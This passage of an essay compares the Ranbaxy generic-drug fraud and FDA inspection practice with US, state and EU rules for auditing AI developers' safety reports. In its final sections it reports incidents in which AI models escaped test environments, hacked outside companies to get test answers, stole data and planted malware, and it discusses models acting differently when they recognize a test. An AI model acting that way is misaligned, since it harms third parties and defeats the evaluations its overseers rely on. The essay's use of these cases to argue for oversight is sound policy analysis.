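The $500 million settlement was less than the $600 million in sales that Ranbaxy made from six months of generic Lipitor. Its profit on those sales was lower, however, and it had other losses, including the barred imports and the abandoned exclusivity periods. Reuters' *Ranbaxy pleads guilty, to pay $500 mln in US settlement* (2013) notes that Ranbaxy had set aside the money in December 2011, a month after the drug's launch. According to Eban, Ranbaxy was the fourth-fastest-growing drug company in the United States by the end of 2012.

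After the plea, the consent decree affected production more than the fine did. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* shows that the agency used the decree to stop US-bound production at Mohali in September 2013 and at Toansa in January 2014. The Toansa ban came only 12 days after inspectors issued their written findings. Sun Pharma, another Indian drugmaker, completed its merger with Ranbaxy in March 2015. The FDA let Mohali resume in 2017 but sent Sun another letter about non-compliance there in 2023, ten years after the plea.

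### Short-notice inspections in India

In *Bottle of Lies* (2019), Eban extended her criticism from Ranbaxy to the wider industry. ProPublica summarizes the book as an account of rampant fraud in Indian factories and of an FDA reluctant to pursue it aggressively. An extract quoted by the chemistry blog Chemjobber (2019) also mentions "compromised investigators" at the FDA. Altaf Lal, who took over the agency's India office in mid-2013, proposed to address both the fraud and the compromised investigators by making every inspection in India unannounced or at short notice. The FDA approved a pilot that December. Eban writes that it produced results immediately. She describes how, in January 2014, two investigators feared that a plant had learned of their planned Monday visit, so they arrived on Sunday instead.

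Figures from the following year fit her account. Rx-360's *GMP Drug Warning Letters Issued in Calendar Year 2015* (2018) reports that 15 of the 19 letters that followed foreign inspections cited data integrity problems, and 10 of those 15 went to India. But the FDA was also paying more attention to India and China at the time, so we can't tell from the letters how much the surprise visits contributed. The visits were unpopular in India, where Business Standard's *Surprises can be unpleasant* (2014) complained that they had become too frequent.

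In *Ensuring Quality and Access* (2026), FDA officials responded to general criticism of generics. They wrote that anecdotes can omit important context, and that safety depends on inspections and monitoring after approval as well as on manufacturers' own tests. They also pointed out that generics had saved more than $3 trillion over a decade. Those savings are a reason to want a reliable supply of generics, but they don't answer Eban's charge that inspections were too weak to catch companies that lied about their tests.

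The Indian pilot did not become standard practice. Congress later directed the FDA to start a new pilot of unannounced visits, which was under way in India by April 2022, according to RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China*. In a 2022 report, GAO advised the agency to decide in advance what the new pilot would measure and how. Because of the pandemic, the FDA made three foreign drug inspections between March and October 1, 2020, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years, according to *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections*, DCAT Value Chain Insights' summary of the GAO report.

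### Exemptions from import bans

Even when the FDA bans imports from a factory with serious problems, some of its drugs may still reach American patients. ProPublica found that since 2013 the agency had exempted at least 150 drugs or ingredients from import bans on more than 20 factories, nearly all in India. Some of these factories had falsified or destroyed test records. At an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant, workers had poured acid on records in a trash bag. The FDA banned imports from two Intas plants in 2023 and granted more than 50 exemptions at the same time.

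The FDA justifies the exemptions as a way to prevent shortages. In 2010 more than 200 critical medicines were in short supply, partly because the agency's own enforcement abroad had shut production lines, and Congress demanded action. Woodcock called the exemptions "a practical approach" and said the alternative might have been a completely unknown manufacturer. The US had only two suppliers of the cancer drug cisplatin, and when one of them, an Intas plant, failed an inspection, it set off a shortage lasting months, according to Schulman and Kellermann in *Substandard Generic Drugs*. A cancer patient with no alternative may well be better off with a drug from a bad factory than with no drug. Schulman and Kellermann also cite an FDA estimate that quality concerns account for more than 60% of generic shortages.

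The risk of shortages justifies letting some drugs in but does not explain why the FDA kept quiet about them or tested so few. A 2012 law required the FDA to report to Congress each year on how it relaxed its rules to prevent shortages. The exemptions first appeared in those reports in 2024, in one footnote, according to a later ProPublica article about two senators who demanded a full list. Woodcock said regular testing was expensive but "would have enhanced our confidence".

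Instead, the FDA required the companies to do extra tests before shipping, sometimes at an independent laboratory and with outside consultants checking the results. A former official involved in the exemptions said this made the odds of a bad drug "tiny". Current and former inspectors objected that it meant trusting companies that the FDA had banned partly for unreliable test results. Hiring an outside laboratory does not fully solve that problem, because some of them falsify data too. The FDA warned about such facilities in June 2026, more than twenty years after the WHO's inspection of Vimta (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*).

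ProPublica also counted more than 600 complaints to the FDA about exempted drugs from three factories. The complaints mentioned about 70 hospitalizations and nine deaths. Such reports can't establish that a drug caused the harm, and the agency received similar complaints about other companies' versions of the drugs.

Enforcement can still take years. Inspectors found serious violations in 2014 at Sun's Halol factory, which was never part of Ranbaxy, but the FDA didn't ban imports from it until December 2022, and then exempted more than a dozen drugs. Sun says it has upgraded the plant and is testing its drugs to verify that they are safe and effective. "Would you trust somebody who repeatedly lies to you?" Thakur, now a drug-safety advocate, asked ProPublica.

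### Surprise visits and product tests since 2025

On May 6, 2025, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025, *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*). It said that foreign companies had often had weeks to prepare, and that it would clarify the rules for investigators to refuse hotels and transport from the companies they inspect. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) lists practical reasons for advance notice: the need to have the right records and staff available, travel arrangements, access to sites, and visas.

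The agency also said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, despite the warning foreign companies received. But GAO's figures for drug plants alone show that from fiscal 2018 through 2020, inspectors found problems serious enough for regulatory action in 11% of both foreign inspections (244 of 2,286) and domestic ones (203 of 1,812), although the rates in India and China were higher. The FDA's claim may cover a different period or include inspections of food and other products. The equal rates do not prove that foreign plants were as good as domestic ones, because the foreign plants usually had notice.

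Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA’s Inspectional Enterprise*, report how the FDA's offices in India and China have changed their practice:

| FDA office | Fiscal 2025: inspections | Unannounced | Fiscal 2026, part of year: inspections | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 139 | 47% | 76 | 87% |
| China | 192 | 19% | 114 | 61% |

In India, the percentages work out to about 65 unannounced visits in fiscal 2025 and 66 in the part of 2026 covered, so the share rose mostly because there were fewer announced visits up to that point. In China, unannounced visits roughly doubled, from about 36 to 70. These counts do not show whether investigators caught more falsified records.

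Inspection coverage has improved since Ranbaxy's time. The FDA inspected 34% of the Indian sites in its catalog in fiscal 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*. In 2009 it inspected about 12% of listed Indian plants, though the two lists may not match exactly. RAPS's *FDA’s drug quality report notes significant uptick* reports that India had the lowest share of acceptable inspection results, at 87%, compared with 93% in China and 98% in Europe. *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency had 200 drug inspectors in March 2026 and planned to hire 45 more.

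Testing of the drugs themselves has changed more slowly. The FDA doubted that testing small samples at one time would reveal wider trends, according to a ProPublica reporter interviewed in PBS's *Investigation raises concerns about lack of FDA quality testing for generic drugs*. Critics reply that even limited testing can find problems the agency misses. Clark (2026) told a Senate committee that the FDA took 11 years to conclude that a generic version of tacrolimus, a transplant drug, was not equivalent to the original. Independent chemical tests had reached effectively the same conclusion in weeks.

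In November 2026 the FDA announced that it would test more drugs, buy them from pharmacies and wholesalers, and publish the results. It did not say how many drugs it would test, how often, or what it would do about manufacturers whose products failed (Roy, 2026, *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*). Manufacturers can't choose samples bought from pharmacies, so the results are more independent than those of the extra tests on exempted drugs. But most of the Ranbaxy samples that the FDA tested had met their specifications, so the agency would still have to inspect the original records as well as test finished drugs.

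## Checking what AI companies report about their own safety tests

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also run their own safety tests and report the results. In a typical test, staff give a model tasks such as planning a cyberattack or troubleshooting work on a dangerous virus, then score its answers to judge how much it could help someone cause harm. The public usually sees only a summary, not the raw data, which consist of the full transcripts and records of which model version staff tested, which safeguards were on and how many attempts the model had.

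### What developers must report

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) places most of its duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

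New York and Illinois have adopted much the same duties. The main differences are in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which revised the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits from January 2028 |
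| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

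The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a way to comply with them. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out, and its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to have independent external evaluators test their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions: a company can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce.

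Federal proposals would go further than the state laws. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require yearly compliance audits of large developers. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safety measures were adequate.

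The bill went to committee in July 2026 and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would override state laws on AI safety reporting and audits, which may make it harder to pass. Republican congressman Chip Roy called overriding state laws a "non-starter" when an earlier draft appeared in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

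### Access to records and surprise visits

Ranbaxy's fraud came to light when people compared its submitted figures with the original records. California's and New York's AI laws give officials no routine right to make that comparison. Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. They must keep the unredacted versions for five years, but neither law entitles the state to ask for them.

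Auditors in Illinois will have access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, though a company can require them to read the material on its premises and forbid notes or copies. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor will judge whether the company followed the law and assess its internal controls. The company then publishes a redacted report. State officials can also ask for the report, but the bill allows the company to give them a redacted copy.

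The FDA was in a similar position when Ranbaxy refused to hand over its consultant's audits. The FDA's Application Integrity Policy (AIP) avoids the problem by having consultants report to the agency and the company at the same time. The FRONTIER Act would require the same of its licensed verifiers, and officials could demand the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. In Europe, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets the Commission request documents from a developer and run its own evaluation of a model.

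None of the three state laws provides for unannounced inspections. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce earlier findings, but the verifier would still have to ask the company for access. Surprise inspections may matter less for AI companies than they did for Ranbaxy, whose staff could produce backdated paper records overnight. If an outside body received a copy of the test logs as the company created them, later changes would be easy to spot. The state laws do not require companies to share their logs this way.

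### Protecting insiders and paying them

Thakur told FDA inspectors what to look for at Ranbaxy, and AI regulators may need similar help. California's SB 53 forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law itself. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees can bring these cases themselves and recover their legal fees.

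California's whistleblower protection for AI workers covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from it late in the bill's passage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. An engineer outside the safety team who found altered test results would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois protects the same group of employees, and New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

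The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft from June, listed a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the following month, has no such section. It could also weaken California's whistleblower protection by overriding the state's reporting duties, which would leave employees with fewer violations to report.

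California and Illinois also require large developers to let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and to pass those concerns to officers and directors every quarter. This helps if the directors don't know about a problem and would want to fix it. At Ranbaxy, a committee of the board had already seen Thakur's findings, so a channel to the directors would probably have changed little.

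Protection from retaliation would also have done little for Thakur, who had already left Ranbaxy when he wrote to the FDA. A reward can give lawyers a reason to pursue a case for years and compensate a whistleblower who may never work in the industry again. Thakur's suit took six years to settle. The prospect of a reward probably did not prompt his first letters, but it may have helped him find a lawyer.

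None of the three state AI laws offers whistleblowers a reward, and the False Claims Act would rarely provide one. That act applies when someone knowingly uses false claims or records to get government money or avoid paying money owed to the government. It applied to Ranbaxy because public health programs had paid for the company's drugs. A developer that sent California a false safety report would not be asking the state for money, so the act would not normally apply. It might apply if a developer sold a model to a federal agency and lied about safety tests that the contract required. An employee could also seek a separate federal reward if a developer had violated securities law by misleading investors about safety.

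### The power to stop a release

The FDA blocked Ranbaxy's shipments and suspended reviews of its applications. The three state laws include no comparable power over unreliable test data. New York and Illinois forbid large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement mostly covers ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day.

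The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison. But the Secretary would first have to determine that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so false test data alone would not be enough. The FDA's AIP requires only serious doubt about a company's data, which is a much lower threshold. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer if it refuses.

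### A $1 million fine and a $500 million settlement

All three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The penalty is a civil fine, which only the state attorney general can seek. Ranbaxy's subsidiary, by contrast, pleaded guilty to felonies that included making false statements to the FDA. Lying to a federal agency is generally a crime, so AI developers could also face criminal charges for lying in their reports if a law like the FRONTIER Act required them to report to the Commerce Department.

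Ranbaxy's $500 million settlement equaled about 22% of its yearly sales of $2.3 billion. If a large AI developer takes in $17 billion in a single quarter, a $1 million fine for a first violation would be about 0.006% of that quarter's revenue, or roughly eight minutes of revenue. At the same quarterly rate, 22% of the developer's yearly revenue would be about $15 billion. For a developer that only just passed the state laws' $500 million threshold, the $1 million fine would be 0.2% of yearly revenue.

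These penalties differ in kind as well as in size. Ranbaxy's was a negotiated total for years of misconduct involving many drugs, and $350 million of it settled claims that public health programs had paid for substandard products. The more the programs had spent, the more Ranbaxy could owe. The AI fines are maximums for single violations, so a company that made many false statements could be fined many times. A state can impose them before anyone has been harmed, but they do not increase with a company's sales or size.

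Legislators chose to keep the fines low. California cut its maximum from $10 million before passing the law, and New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even $30 million would be less than 0.2% of the hypothetical developer's quarterly revenue. The FRONTIER Act would count each day of a continuing violation separately, so a year-long violation could cost $365 million. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same hypothetical developer, 3% would be about $2 billion.

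### Audits or approval

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework" and propose third-party audits, in which an outside body uses non-public information to check a company's claims. They define four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice. The second, which they recommend that the most advanced companies adopt soon, requires more access and relies less on what the company says. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An audit today might catch a company as determined to deceive as Ranbaxy was, but could not be relied on to do so.

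Another difficulty is keeping auditors independent. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditors, and payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose and pay the auditor, though payment for the Illinois audits and the similar federal ones could not depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would have to show they were independent of the industry. They could lose their licenses for missing serious problems, but would be immune from most lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe.

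A New York State Senate bill, S. 10373, comes closest to what Thakur's team did. It would have outside verifiers report whether a developer's statements to the public and the government were inconsistent with their own findings.

The alternative is to require approval before release, as the FDA does. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. The department would run the main tests, which the FDA leaves to the company in its system for generics.

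*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines when this kind of approval can work. The regulator needs an identifiable product, known companies, accepted ways to measure risk, and the ability to see that development and testing are taking place. Carpenter and Ezell find that AI fits poorly in several respects. The product is hard to define, many parties can be involved in building and using it, and nobody knows the full range of possible harms well enough to assign probabilities to them. They think better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could reduce some of these problems.

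Carpenter and Ezell also argue that approval gives drug companies a reason to behave well, because their future profits depend on the regulator's trust. Ranbaxy is a counterexample, since it had many applications awaiting approval, but the reward for filing first gave it a reason to invent data. Their argument mainly concerns new drugs, whose trials many outsiders can observe, and generic companies' tests were less visible. An AI developer that is racing to release a model, and whose tests few outsiders can see, may be in a position closer to Ranbaxy's than to that of a company running a large clinical trial.

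People rarely cite Ranbaxy directly in debates about AI. One exception is a comment in an online discussion of a report on the FDA as a model for AI regulation. The commenter argued that the FDA works to prevent the risks it has planned for, but reacted terribly when a whistleblower reported a risk it hadn't planned for. Since AI's risks are poorly understood, a similar agency might be strict about some dangers and slow to respond to others.

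The FDA already knew that companies might commit fraud, having written the AIP in response to the generics scandal of the 1980s. It asked for inspections within about two months of Thakur's first letter, but did not apply the AIP to Ranbaxy until 2009. The case is therefore better evidence that an agency can be slow to use its powers than that it cannot handle unexpected risks.

### False, selective and weak tests

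There is no public evidence that a frontier AI developer has invented safety results as Ranbaxy did. Inventing results for a model already on sale would also be riskier than it was for Ranbaxy, because outsiders can often run similar tests in far less time than a drug stability study takes. They cannot test models that a company uses only internally.

Selective reporting is harder to rule out. A developer could test a model several times and publish the most reassuring result, much as generic companies could once submit only the bioequivalence study that passed. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. The state bans on misleading statements might cover selective reporting, but someone would first have to discover that results were missing.

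An honest report can also be wrong because the company missed something. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic, a rival developer, then searched its own records. It found that some months earlier a contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access, and that its models had hacked three other companies as a result. The models had stolen data in one case and planted malware in another, and Anthropic had not noticed at the time.

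Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, use these incidents to argue for the FRONTIER Act. They write that the public knows about the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This claim is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Hugging Face's security team had also noticed suspicious activity in the OpenAI incident. Unlike Ranbaxy, however, both companies volunteered damaging information.

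California's law may not have required them to report either incident. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes any loss of control over a model, whether or not anyone is hurt.

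Even complete and accurate AI test results are harder to judge than drug data. Generic drugs usually have to meet the same bioequivalence limits. AI tests mostly have no agreed methods or pass marks, and the state laws let each developer set its own risk thresholds. A company could therefore pass an Illinois audit by faithfully following a weak framework. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers judge whether the framework was adequate, but its standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree on whether they do. Models also change after release, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn.

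Unlike a tablet, a model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. If it acts more cautiously in tests than in ordinary use, the transcripts will be genuine and the reported scores will match them, but the conclusion about its ordinary behavior will still be wrong. Comparing the report with the raw data would not reveal this. Auditors would also need to run tests that the model could not distinguish from ordinary use and check how it behaves after release.
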